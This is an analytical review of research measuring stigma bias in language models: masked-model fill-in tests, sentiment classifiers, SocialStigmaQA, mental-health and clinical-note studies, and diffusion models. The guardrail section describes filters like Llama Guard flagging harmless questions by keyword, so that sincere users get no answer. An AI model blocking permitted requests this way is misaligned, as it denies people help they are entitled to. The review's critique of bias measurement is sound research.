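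The closest test to this one used generative models. Gueorguieva and Caliskan compared the share of biased answers for each of the 93 stigmas with people's ratings of the six features of stigma. Peril, or how threatening people consider a condition, had a correlation of 0.65 with the share of biased answers. They calculated this over 279 pairs, using three models for each stigma, so each human rating appears three times and the pairs are not independent. With 93 independent pairs, the 95% interval would run from about 0.51 to 0.75, still clearly positive.

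This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because peril is not the same as social distance, although Mei and colleagues note that people want more distance from conditions they see as dangerous. The result could also reflect reasonable caution. People see gang members as among the most perilous groups, and a model's advice against hiring one might reflect prejudice or only caution.

A high correlation would mean that the test measures what its designers intended, not that the model is behaving well. Gueorguieva and Caliskan say that answering exactly like people is not the ultimate goal, since people's answers can be biased too. A low correlation would be harder to interpret, because the prompts might have failed or the model might have learned a different pattern of prejudice from the one in the survey. The correlation between the experts and the public would be a benchmark. If it were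 only 0.70, we shouldn't expect a model's correlation with people to be much higher.

Some conditions appear on the list both as current and as in remission, which allows a finer test. Most people would presumably rather rent a room to someone whose schizophrenia is in remission than to someone who has symptoms now. A model that reacts only to the word "schizophrenia" would give the two similar scores. If the models' scores were lower for remission in roughly the same cases as people's ratings, that would be good evidence that the models respond to the description of the person and not just to the name of the illness.

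## Whether the score predicts bias in sentiment classifiers

Mei and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether a bad score in the fill-in-the-blank test means that a product built on the model will be biased. They used four sentiment classifiers, all fine-tuned from masked models. Across the conditions, the classifier results had a correlation of 0.79 with the fill-in-the-blank results. This is weaker evidence of a link than its size suggests, because pooling and averaging both inflate the correlation, and studies that pair a model with its own application have often found weak or unstable links.

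### Four classifiers and two sentences

Mei and colleagues put each condition into two sentences, "They are people who have [are] …" and "These are people who have [are] …". They wanted sentences that mean almost nothing apart from the condition, which researchers call semantically bleached. As baselines they used "They are people" and "These are people", and none of the classifiers labelled either one negative. (The BERTweet classifier called the first positive and the second neutral, so even this tiny change could alter a label.)

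The third column of the table gives the share of negative labels for stigmatized conditions minus the share for controls. The last column gives the fill-in-the-blank test gap for the parent model or its nearest relative in the study.

| Classifier | Possible labels | Difference in negative labels | Parent model | Parent's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned on SST-2 | Two | 0.65 | DistilBERT | 0.10 |
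| TwitterRB | Three | 0.58 | RoBERTa-base, with further training on tweets | 0.22 (without the tweets) |
| BERTweet | Three | 0.51 | BERTweet-base | 0.20 |
| SiEBERT | Two | 0.28 | RoBERTa-large | 0.28 |

Across the four classifiers combined, 69 of the 93 stigmatized conditions got a negative label more than half the time, compared with 3 of the 29 controls. For 27 stigmatized conditions, including unemployment, illiteracy and being unattractive, every label was negative.

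Some of those labels may be correct, since a sentence like "They are people who have lung cancer" conveys bad news without expressing disapproval. Mei and colleagues did not ask people to label the sentences, so we can't tell how many of the negative labels a fair reader would agree with. All four classifiers also labelled "They are people who have less than a high school education" as negative, which is harder to defend.

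Mei and colleagues also recorded only each classifier's most probable label, not its probability, so a sentence with a 51% probability of being negative counts the same as one with 99%. Two of the classifiers have no neutral label, so they classify even a neutral statement as positive or negative.

One control, "Caucasian", also received only negative labels, although its fill-in-the-blank score was below one half. Mei and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps writers seldom mention that someone is white except in crime reports and arguments about race, and the classifiers learned the tone of those texts. "Caucasian" can't serve as a control for ethnicity here, because "Black" and "Asian American" couldn't receive a higher share of negative labels. "European American", the other ethnic control, would be more useful.

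### Other sentences give other results

Venkit and Wilson (2021), in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, used ten templates to test several sentiment tools, including one based on DistilBERT. They compared clinical terms such as "hearing loss", everyday terms such as "deaf", and ordinary adjectives such as "tall". The table gives DistilBERT's average scores for four of the templates, on a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

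| Template | Clinical terms | Everyday terms | Ordinary adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are parents of a ____ child | −0.92 | −0.94 | 0.98 |
| There was a ____ person at school | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| I have a ____ friend | −0.55 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| My ____ neighbour has a butterfly garden | −0.02 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The difference between everyday disability terms and ordinary adjectives is 1.92 in the sentence about parents but only 0.12 in the one about the garden. A study using only one of these sentences could find a large bias or almost none. Mei and colleagues got consistent results from their two sentences, but those sentences differ by one word, so the consistency is weak evidence that other wordings would give similar results.

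*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared nine bleached sentences in a test for gender bias and found that their results often correlated weakly or even negatively. The results for "There is the ____" and "The ____ is there" had a slight negative correlation, even though the two sentences contain the same words.

Five of Venkit and Wilson's templates, including the four in the table, are neutral, and the other five contain an emotional word such as "disgusted" or "wonderful". On average, DistilBERT scored the clinical terms 1.45 lower than the ordinary adjectives in the neutral templates, but only 0.24 lower in the emotional ones. The feeling expressed in an emotional sentence seems to determine most of its score. A classifier's bias is therefore probably strongest on neutral statements like "They are people who have depression", and may be much smaller on a product review that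 happens to mention depression.

### Testing the correlation of 0.79

Across the 122 conditions, Mei and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between a condition's overall negative-attitude score, averaged over six masked models, and its share of negative labels, pooled over four classifiers.

The calculation pools stigmatized conditions and controls. Because the stigmatized conditions average higher on both measures, pooling alone would produce a positive correlation, even if the two measures were unrelated within each group.

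To see how much this matters, let $\Delta_x$ be the gap in scores between the two groups and $\Delta_y$ the difference in negative labels. Let $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ be the standard deviations inside each group, $\rho$ the correlation inside each group, and $q$ the share of conditions that are stigmatized. For simplicity, assume that both groups have the same spread and the same $\rho$. The correlation for the pooled data is then

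$$r = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y + q(1-q)\,\Delta_x\Delta_y}{\sqrt{\left(\sigma_x^2 + q(1-q)\Delta_x^2\right)\left(\sigma_y^2 + q(1-q)\Delta_y^2\right)}}$$

Here $q$ is 93/122, $\Delta_x$ is 0.21 and $\Delta_y$ is about 0.5, the average for the four classifiers. Mei and colleagues don't report the spreads, so the table shows results under three assumptions about them.

| Spread of scores, $\sigma_x$ | Spread of negative labels, $\sigma_y$ | Pooled $r$ if $\rho = 0$ | $\rho$ needed for $r = 0.79$ |
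|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Under the middle assumption, two measures that are unrelated within each group would still have a correlation of 0.39 when the groups are pooled. But pooling is unlikely to account for all of the 0.79. Among the stigmatized conditions, 27 got only negative labels and 24 got them at most half the time, so the share of negative labels has a standard deviation of at least 0.18. The first row is therefore close to the worst case for the labels, and even there, a correlation of 0.79 requires a fairly clear relation within the groups. Stigmatized conditions that bring out more negative words probably do tend to get more negative labels. Calculating the correlation for the 93 stigmatized conditions alone would confirm this.

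Averaging also raises the correlation, because it evens out the quirks of individual models. If any two of the six masked models had a correlation of 0.5 across conditions, and so did any two of the four classifiers, a correlation of 0.79 between the two averages would correspond to about 0.48 between a typical single model and a typical single classifier. The lower figure is the relevant one for developers, because they use one model rather than an average of six.

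The correlation also does not show that a classifier got its bias from the language model it was built from, since the same bias could have come from the labelled examples used to train it. Mei and colleagues say that such inheritance is possible, but note that they did not compare any language model with the classifier built from it.

The first table in this section allows a rough match between classifiers and the language models in the fill-in-the-blank test, and the order of bias is nearly reversed between the two. DistilBERT had the smallest gap in the fill-in-the-blank test, but its classifier had the largest difference in negative labels. RoBERTa-large had the largest gap, but its classifier, SiEBERT, had the smallest difference. The correlation over the four pairs is −0.86, which could easily be chance with so few pairs (p is about 0.14), and TwitterRB's true parent wasn't in the study.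 The labelled examples used to train the classifiers might explain the reversal. The DistilBERT classifier was trained only on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, while SiEBERT was trained on a wide range of datasets and is about 15 percentage points more accurate on varied text. The number of possible labels can't explain the reversal, since both classifiers have two.

A correlation of 0.79 across conditions is compatible with a negative correlation across models. For example, all the models could rank criminal records above breast cancer and breast cancer above marriage, while the model with the largest gap produced the least biased classifier. So the score may help predict which groups a classifier will treat worst without helping to choose the least biased model.

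### Comparing models

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, tested 19 models, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. One of their measures uses a fill-in-the-blank prompt, such as "The [group] is ____", and applies Kurita and colleagues' correction for how common a word is. For each model, they calculated how much this measure varied between groups. They then fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments or hate speech and calculated how much the rate of false alarms varied between groups. If the fill-in-the-blank measure predicted bias in the classifiers, models whose scores varied more between groups would also have false alarm rates that varied more.

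| Application | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.26 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Hate speech | 0.10 | 0.73 | −0.38 |

Half of these correlations are negative. Someone who picked the model with the smallest racial differences in the fill-in-the-blank test would tend to get a fairer hate speech detector but, if anything, a less fair toxicity detector.

Part of the problem may be that the two tests measure different things, since a word can be unpleasant without being toxic. Matching the tests helps in some cases but not all. Cao and colleagues recalculated another measure, based on the models' internal representations of words, using toxic words instead of unpleasant ones. For gender, its correlation with the toxicity of text that the models wrote rose from 0.21 to 0.91, but its correlation with the toxic-comment detector rose only from −0.12 to 0.04.

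Other comparisons include too few models to show much. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* fine-tuned five models to predict occupations from biographies and found strong correlations for some bias measures and weaker ones for others. With five models, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant. *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models* reports that CrowS-Pairs scores rose with unfairness in hate speech detection while another bias measure fell, but it tested only three models, and none of the correlations was significant.

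A high correlation may also depend on using the same text for both tests. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated an experiment in which gender bias inside a model had correlated strongly with gender bias in its application. When it measured the two on different datasets, the correlation almost disappeared ($r^2$ = 0.025). Mei and colleagues used the same names for the conditions in both of their experiments, so an oddly worded name could have affected both results in the same way.

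### Changing the bias on purpose

A more direct test is to change the bias inside a model and see whether the application's bias changes too. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) did this with static word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. They made the embeddings more or less biased, trained systems on them, and measured how much the systems' accuracy differed between groups.

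They found no consistent relation across hundreds of trained systems. The clearest was in English coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to), but it appeared with only one of the two types of embedding. Spanish hate speech detection showed no overall relation for either women or migrants. A later reanalysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), matched the word lists in the two tests and found moderate to high correlations for coreference, but still little or none for hate speech.

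In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the stigma test. They adapted Hutchinson and colleagues' method to RoBERTa-base, using sentences like "My gay sibling is ____" with 50 terms for gender, race, religion and sexuality. A sentiment classifier scored the model's 20 most probable words for each blank. They then fine-tuned the same model on nearly 130,000 Wikipedia discussion comments to detect toxicity, and measured how often it flagged harmless comments that mentioned each term.

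Terms that led the model to fill in more negative words also caused more false alarms, with a correlation of 0.59. But harmful associations in the labelled comments explained more of the bias than the filled-in words did. In a regression, a rise of one standard deviation in negative sentiment was associated with 3.7% more false alarms, and a 10% rise in the share of toxic comments among those mentioning a term with 6.3% more.

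Steed and colleagues then replaced the pretrained model with one whose parameters were random, so that it could learn only from the labelled comments. It was much less accurate, but its bias across the 50 terms still correlated at 0.64 with the pretrained version's. In a second task, predicting occupations from biographies, the correlation was 0.93. A standard method for removing bias from the pretrained model made little difference in the second task. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

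Another of their experiments suggests that the pretrained model matters more than this might imply. When they removed every mention of the 50 terms from the labelled comments, the pretrained model's bias barely changed (a correlation of 0.93 with the original). Without pretraining, the same removal made the pattern almost disappear (0.09). The most likely explanation is that pretraining and the labelled comments can each produce the bias on their own.

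This is more encouraging for the stigma test than the main result. Wikipedia commenters often use "gay" as an insult, so the labelled comments could teach a classifier that association directly. Film reviews probably mention psoriasis or parole far less often. For such conditions, a sentiment classifier may therefore rely more on associations from the language model it was fine-tuned from. The fill-in-the-blank score may then predict the classifier's behaviour better, though nobody seems to have tested this.

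Reducing bias before fine-tuning can also work in some cases. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that an extra round of training designed to reduce bias, followed by ordinary fine-tuning, was effective in experiments on four tasks, including hate speech detection.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have not settled the question. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) examined Bengali sentiment classifiers built from two masked models. Some sets of labelled examples produced a bias towards the same gender, religion or nationality whichever model the researchers started from, but with other sets the direction of the bias depended on the model. *From Global to Local* (2025), which studies models that link images with text, concludes that bias from pretraining is largely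 irrelevant after adaptation.

*Bias after Prompting* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for language models that users adapt with written instructions. It used the same measure before and after adaptation and found that bias could carry over. This is plausible because instructions leave a model's parameters unchanged, whereas fine-tuning can overwrite the associations that the first test measured.

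Even so, a model's associations don't necessarily affect its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight current generative models with Chilean surnames. When asked to divide 100 points between levels of university prestige and types of school, seven of the eight gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones. The difference reached 62 points in Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models then scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with only the name changed. For five models, including Gemini, the effect of an elite surname was within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names.

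Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% interval is about −0.59 to 0.79, so this result rules out very little. The near-zero effects on decisions are better evidence. But the models could base those decisions on the applicants' detailed qualifications instead of their surnames, while a sentiment classifier given "They are people who have depression" has no information about the people except their condition.

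### What to measure in a fine-tuned model

The fill-in-the-blank score can help a developer decide which conditions to check first, but the developer has to run the check on the fine-tuned model. A low score doesn't show that the fine-tuned model is unbiased. In the 2024 reanalysis of word embeddings, the accuracy measure F1 still differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences when the bias score was zero.

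A good first check is to take $n$ real texts from the application, such as reviews or job applications, and write two versions of each, one naming a stigmatized condition $c$ and one naming a control. If $f$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the negative label, the average effect of the condition is

$$D_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i^{c}) - f(x_i^{\text{control}})\right]$$

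Using probabilities avoids treating 51% and 99% as the same result, and using real texts shows whether the effect persists when the text contains other information. The developer should also count how many final decisions change. If a system rejects only texts whose probability of being negative is above 0.9, a rise from 0.88 to 0.92 changes the decision, but a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 does not.

The second check compares error rates, and it needs texts that people have labelled. For a content filter, a developer would compare how often it removes harmless posts that mention schizophrenia and harmless posts that mention diabetes. This avoids the problem of sentences that really are negative, because the filter makes an error only when it disagrees with the human label. But it takes a lot of labelling. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10% requires about 435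 harmless posts for each condition, or some 40,000 for all 93 stigmas. Few developers will label that many, so it makes sense to use the paired texts to find the conditions with the largest effects and collect labelled posts for those. Both checks need repeating whenever the developer changes the labelled examples used to train the classifier, since these can change the bias even when the parent model stays the same.

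## Measuring the same stigmas in models that generate text

A chatbot writes whole answers, so researchers have no blank whose predicted words they can collect and label. They often can't see the token probabilities either, because companies that offer a model over the internet may return only the text. The text can also change between runs if the software uses sampling, which draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question may get a "yes" and then a "no". With greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable next token.

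Chatbots also differ from masked models in their training. Developers train them further to follow instructions and give good answers, often with a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. A chatbot can learn from this training not to openly reject a tenant with schizophrenia, yet still associate schizophrenia with danger.

This training probably doesn't affect all stigmas equally. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports tests of five reward models on pairs of sentences, one of which fits a stereotype. All five preferred the sentence that went against the stereotype for religion, and four clearly did so for race, but all five preferred the stereotyped sentence for gender. Le Jeune and colleagues found that chatbots also underrate the harm of stereotypes about income and education, so developers may have done less about stigmas like poverty.

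### An answer key instead of labelled words

For SocialStigmaQA, Nagireddy and colleagues put the 93 stigmas into 37 everyday situations. In one, a landlord asks whether to renew the lease of a tenant who has the stigma. In another, a family doctor asks whether to refuse a new patient who has it. An answer key records which reply counts as biased ("no" for the lease and "yes" for the patient), so nobody has to label any words.

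Each situation comes in four styles.

| Style | What the prompt contains | Ideal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The situation and the stigma | Can't tell |
| Positive | Also a point in the person's favour, such as being a perfect fit for the job | The opposite of the biased answer |
| Doubt | Also a remark that the user is unsure what to do | Can't tell |
| No stigma | The situation alone | None, since this is the baseline |

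Three styles, 37 situations and 93 stigmas make 10,323 prompts, and the 37 baseline prompts bring the total to 10,360.

The first results, from 2023, are mostly of historical interest. Two open models, Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, gave biased answers to between 45% and 59% of the prompts. Their answers were biased most often for stigmas related to sex and drugs, and less often for those that refer directly to race or gender, much as in the masked models.

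But the totals partly reflect how often a model answers "no" regardless of the prompt. With greedy decoding, Flan-T5 gave the biased answer to 69% of the prompts where that answer is "no" and to only 5% of those where it is "yes". The published averages imply that "no" is the biased answer in 23 of the 37 situations, so a model that always answered "no" would score 62%, and one that always answered "yes" would score 38%.

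The pattern was even clearer when the prompt told Flan-T5 to think step by step. It answered "yes" to 42% and "no" to 53% of the prompts where "yes" is biased, and "yes" to 41% and "no" to 54% of those where "no" is biased. On average, its answers hardly depended on which answer was biased, and random answers with a slight lean towards "no" would have given the same overall score of 49%. That score is therefore nearly uninformative, though the model may still be biased, since its answers could have varied between stigmas. The score could also vary by more than 10 points with the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the software draws.

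### Three later models

Gueorguieva and Caliskan ran the same benchmark on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each: IBM's Granite 3.0, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. They removed the "can't tell" option and told the models to answer yes or no and then explain, because the models otherwise tended to write long replies without a direct answer. They counted any reply without a clear yes or no as unbiased.

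Leaving out "can't tell" raises the number of biased answers, because that is the ideal answer to most of the prompts. Counting unclear replies as unbiased lowers the number, and makes a model that avoids answering look fair. Granite had the lowest share of biased answers, at 24.6%, compared with 32.9% for Mistral and 33.5% for Llama. The paper doesn't report how many replies were unclear, so Granite's lower share may reflect less bias or more unclear replies.

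Prompts that named a stigma got 30% more biased answers than baseline prompts, which did not name one. This is probably a relative increase rather than a rise of 30 percentage points. The models gave biased answers to about 30% of all prompts, so a rise of 30 points would put the baseline rate near zero, whereas a relative increase of 30% would put it at about 23%. A relative increase also fits better with the finding that baseline prompts did not differ significantly from positive ones. If so, most of the biased answers would have occurred without any stigma, and naming one added only about seven points on average.

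The clusters of stigmas behind that average differ widely. In the threatening cluster, which includes criminal records, 60% of answers were biased, compared with 11% for sociodemographic stigmas. If the baseline was about 23%, naming a sociodemographic stigma roughly halved the share of biased answers. That would fit the researchers' suggestion that developers' work on protected groups explains the low rate. It would be interesting to see whether ethnic groups ever score below the baseline in masked models, which have had no such training.

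Of the human ratings, peril was the best predictor of biased answers. Persistence also predicted them, and models gave more biased answers about stigmas that people see as temporary than about lasting ones (a correlation of −0.37). Both effects remained significant when the analysis included all the other ratings.

Gueorguieva and Caliskan also had the models rate each stigma on the six features. The models' ratings matched people's moderately well for some features, with a correlation of up to 0.69 for how likely a stigma is to provoke disgust. For concealability, the correlation was negative in all three models. People gave wheelchair use a rating of 5.69 out of 6, meaning very hard to hide, while the models gave it an average of 2.8. People gave a past abortion 0.11, while Granite gave it 4.52.

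The researchers suggest that models can't reason about how stigmas physically appear. A simpler explanation is that the models sometimes reversed this confusing scale, even though the prompt defined each number. This makes it hard to interpret their finding that stigmas with high concealability ratings from the models got more biased answers.

### Filters that block questions

Developers often screen a chatbot's prompts with a guardrail model, a separate model that flags harmful ones. Gueorguieva and Caliskan ran all the prompts through each developer's guardrail model and counted an answer as unbiased if its prompt had been flagged. The last column of the table adds a comparison they don't make, the reduction in bias expected from flagging the same share of prompts at random.

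| Filter | Prompts flagged | Biased answers before | Biased answers after | Reduction in points | Reduction from random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 31.9% | 24.6% | 14.2% | 10.4 | 7.8 |
| Mistral Moderation | 23.5% | 32.9% | 25.1% | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| Llama Guard | 7.6% | 33.5% | 32.1% | 1.4 | 2.5 |

Granite's filter did better than chance, Mistral's did no better than chance, and Llama Guard did worse, so it mostly flagged questions the model would have answered without bias. Llama Guard also flagged only 44 of the 10,360 prompts as hateful, and Granite Guardian's category for social bias caught only 0.76% of them.

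Gueorguieva and Caliskan suspect the filters react to keywords. For example, Llama Guard classified a question about someone who has had sex for money as a sex-related crime. Blocking such a question may not be an improvement, because a landlord who sincerely wants advice about a tenant gets none.

### The missing "can't tell"

Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SDARE-Bench*, got far lower scores when they ran SocialStigmaQA on eight models with "can't tell" as an option. The average was 2.4%, and seven of the eight models were below 2.2%. Mistral 7B scored 1.8%, compared with 32.9% in the forced-choice version. The two teams may have used different releases of Mistral, but the extra option is probably the main reason for the difference. (Flan-T5 had the option too, and used it for fewer than one prompt in ten, so a model also has to have learned to take it.)

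The two figures measure different things, and neither is the true amount of bias. A forced choice shows which way a model leans when it has to decide, which is closer to what the fill-in-the-blank test measures. The version with three options is a better guide to what a user would read. A company that lets a model approve or reject tenants has in effect removed the "can't tell" option, so the higher figure is more relevant to it.

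### Survey questions about mental illness

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health*, asked chatbots questions similar to those of the Social Distance Scale. The questions were about fictional people in short descriptions from an American national survey. Each person had symptoms of depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, or, as a control, only "daily troubles" such as occasional worry or poor sleep. Varying the person's gender, race and level of education gave 72 descriptions, and 14 questions about each gave 1,008 questions in total.

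The overall stigma score averages the answers to six of the questions. Five are about contact, such as working closely with the person or having them marry into the family, and one is about whether the person is likely to be violent. GPT-4o gave stigmatizing answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75%. No model showed any stigma towards the person with daily troubles. All five models always answered against having the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family. Larger models did not clearly show less stigma.

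Moore and colleagues got these results even though they had given the models a summary of good therapeutic practice, which included not stigmatizing clients. In most cases, the models showed as much or more stigma without the summary.

The descriptions avoid the problem of naming each illness, but they differ in behaviour as well as illness. The man with schizophrenia hears voices and walks up and down his room at night, whereas the person with daily troubles enjoys company. If a model's answers reject socializing with the first man, the model may be responding to the behaviour described rather than to mental illness. A better control would be someone whose physical illness disrupts daily life as much.

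Asking a chatbot who may marry into its family is also odd, because it has no family. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that answers to such questions may not correlate with anything else a model does. Their results are a good reason to test therapy chatbots for stigma, but weaker evidence of how those chatbots treat clients. The models they tested also date from 2023 and 2024.

Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, repeated the test with eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and added four conditions, including bipolar disorder and eating disorders. The researchers, who work for the online therapy company BetterHelp, made each model write out its reasoning before choosing an answer. They found substantially more stigma in the reasoning than in the answers. In one example, a model would accept a woman with depression into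 the family because her condition is treatable, which suggests an untreatable condition would be a reason to reject her.

The size of this difference depends on a low threshold. Two clinical psychologists rated passages from 1 to 5, and a passage counts as stigmatizing from 2, "low stigma". They agreed well, with a weighted kappa of 0.75, but that figure covers only 49 of the 100 passages they rated. The researchers had dropped the rest, including every passage with an average rating below 2. The stigma rate depends on telling "none" from "low", and the kappa leaves out many of the passages that would have tested this. The final choices, by contrast, were scored leniently, since "do not know" counted as free of stigma.

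### Prompts that already contain the stigma

In all the tests described so far, the prompt describes a person and the model supplies the judgement. In two studies from 2026, someone in the prompt is already prejudiced, and the researchers instead check whether the model goes along with the prejudice.

Fong and colleagues used GPT and Gemini models to write 1,138 requests from individual users and 1,388 conversations between four people, each ending with a request to an AI assistant. In one conversation, Leo asks his friends for a $300 loan, and they hesitate because he has been homeless. The researchers removed anything that any of five harmful-content detectors flagged, so the prejudice that remains is politely worded. Eight models then wrote open-ended replies.

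Four experts labelled 1,392 of the replies. The researchers used these labels to train a classifier based on DeBERTa, a variant of BERT, which then labelled the rest. On labelled replies left out of training, the classifier matched the experts' judgement of whether a reply contained stigma 91% of the time.

The experts' agreement with each other, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.82 for replies to single users and 0.72 for replies to groups. These values aren't directly comparable with kappa because AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one label dominates. For example, if two annotators each call 90 of 100 items negative and disagree on ten, kappa is 0.44 and AC1 is 0.88.

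On average, 31% of replies to single users and 69% of replies to groups contained stigma. Fong and colleagues conclude that models do worse in group conversations, which is probably true, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Nearly a third of the single-user requests are controls without any stigma, compared with under a fifth of the group conversations. Many of the single users are also targets of the stigma themselves.

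| Who is asking, or the situation | Replies with stigma |
|---|---|
| Single user who is the target | 12.8% |
| Single user who has turned the stigma on themselves | 25.0% |
| Single user who backs up someone else's prejudice | 63.5% |
| Single user who expresses the prejudice | 69.0% |
| Group with stigma, but without group pressure | 79.9% |
| Group in which one speaker expresses prejudice and the other three back it up | 97.5% |

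In the published group examples, the prejudiced speaker makes the final request. If those examples are typical, the fairest comparison is between 69% and 80%, which are much closer than 31% and 69%.

The 97.5% also needs context. In the published example of group pressure, the speaker tells the assistant to say that leaving out a friend whose partner drinks is the right call. A model that follows this instruction will produce a stigmatizing reply. Not objecting is a real failure, but it may have little to do with what the model associates with alcohol.

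When the prompt contained no stigma, the models almost never added any. The classifier flagged only 14 of roughly 4,900 replies. However, most of these control prompts probably name no stigmatized condition, since the instructions for writing them don't mention one. The benchmark therefore lacks the most interesting case for this question, a friendly request that happens to mention someone has schizophrenia.

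In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied how the doctor wrote about a patient's illness in medical notes while keeping the illness the same. The notes covered sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. Each had a neutral version and others with up to 21 phrases that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between four treatments, which the researchers scored from 0 for the most dismissive to 100 for the most comprehensive. The models also answered a questionnaire about attitudes to the patient.

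All nine models tended to choose less treatment after the stigmatizing notes. A single stigmatizing sentence had a significant effect, and more sentences had a larger one. Expressions of doubt lowered the treatment scores most, while blame worsened the attitude scores most. The patient's race, gender and age had far smaller effects. Letting the models reason at greater length reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and having a model first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less.

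Huang and colleagues write that all objective clinical parameters were identical in both versions. This is true of the vital signs and laboratory results, but some phrases changed other facts about the patient with sickle cell disease:

| Neutral version | Stigmatizing version |
|---|---|
| Sometimes needs more oxycodone than prescribed | Frequently overuses it and runs out early |
| Had difficulty getting to an appointment | Did not turn up |
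| Is not tolerating the oxygen mask | Refuses to wear it and has sworn at a nurse |

A careful doctor might also prescribe opioids more cautiously to someone who frequently runs out early. The scoring treats the highest dose as the best care, which isn't always right. Some of the effect may be a response to information about the patient. This explanation works less well for wording like "insists" in place of "reports", and separate results for such wording would be useful.

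### Labels and controls in the different designs

The studies use the word "stigma" for quite different measurements.

| Study | What gets a label or score | Who decides what counts as stigma | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | Single predicted words | Researchers, word by word | 29 other conditions, and prompts with no condition |
| Nagireddy and colleagues; Gueorguieva and Caliskan | A yes or no | The benchmark's answer key | The same question with no stigma |
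| Moore and colleagues | A multiple-choice answer | A scoring rule set in advance | A person with daily troubles |
| Sankar and colleagues | Written reasoning | Categories and ratings from clinical psychologists | A person with daily troubles, and the final choice |
| Fong and colleagues | A free reply | Four experts, then a classifier | Requests without stigma |
| Huang and colleagues | A treatment and an attitude score | A scoring rule set in advance | The same patient in neutral words |

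An answer key avoids disputes about whether "hard" is a negative word, but SocialStigmaQA also dropped the control conditions and kept only the baseline. In the masked models, even the controls tended to score above a similar baseline, so some of the 30% increase may come from mentioning any personal detail about the tenant. Adding Mei and colleagues' 29 controls to the benchmark would take only 3,219 more prompts and make the two studies much easier to compare.

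### Newer masked models and diffusion models

Nobody seems to have run the fill-in-the-blank stigma test on ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT. *IndiCASA* (2025), a study of bias in India, uses ModernBERT, but to compare numerical representations of whole sentences. Recent fill-in-the-blank work still uses older models. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025), for example, applies Kurita and colleagues' method to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025) scores pairs of sentences using Dutch, English and French masked models. In that study, religion, disability and physical appearance had the highest bias scores, and race and gender often had lower ones.

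Diffusion language models are a more interesting case, because they write text by filling in masked words. They start with an answer made up entirely of mask tokens and replace a few at a time, using the context on both sides. Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, tested three of them, LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, on questions about two people where the text doesn't give enough information to choose between them. The score is

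$$s = \frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}} - n_{\text{opposite}}}{n_{\text{all}}}$$

where the counts are of answers that pick the person who fits the stereotype, answers that pick the other person, and all answers, including the correct one that nobody can tell. LLaDA scored 0.47 for age, 0.37 for physical appearance and 0.26 for disability, but only 0.03 for race. That is much the same order as in the Dutch study, although the methods have little in common.

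Each model's score also changed by more than 40% depending on settings such as how many words it fills in at once and in what order. The ranking of the three models changed with these settings too. A single score for a diffusion model therefore means little unless the researchers report the settings. *Noise Out, Bias In* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaDA gave stigmatizing answers 17.6% of the time on seven race-related stigmas from SocialStigmaQA, with "can't tell" as an option.

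Neither team tried the original test, although it would suit these models well. The room-rental sentence could go where the model normally writes its answer, with a single word masked, and the probabilities could be read off as with BERT. Because the model would fill in only one word, the order and the number of words per step would no longer matter, so most of the variation that Saito and colleagues found should disappear. Two adjacent masks would allow answers like "not safe", which a single blank excludes. Running the test on the same model before and after instruction training would also show whether that training weakens the association or only makes the model less likely to express it.
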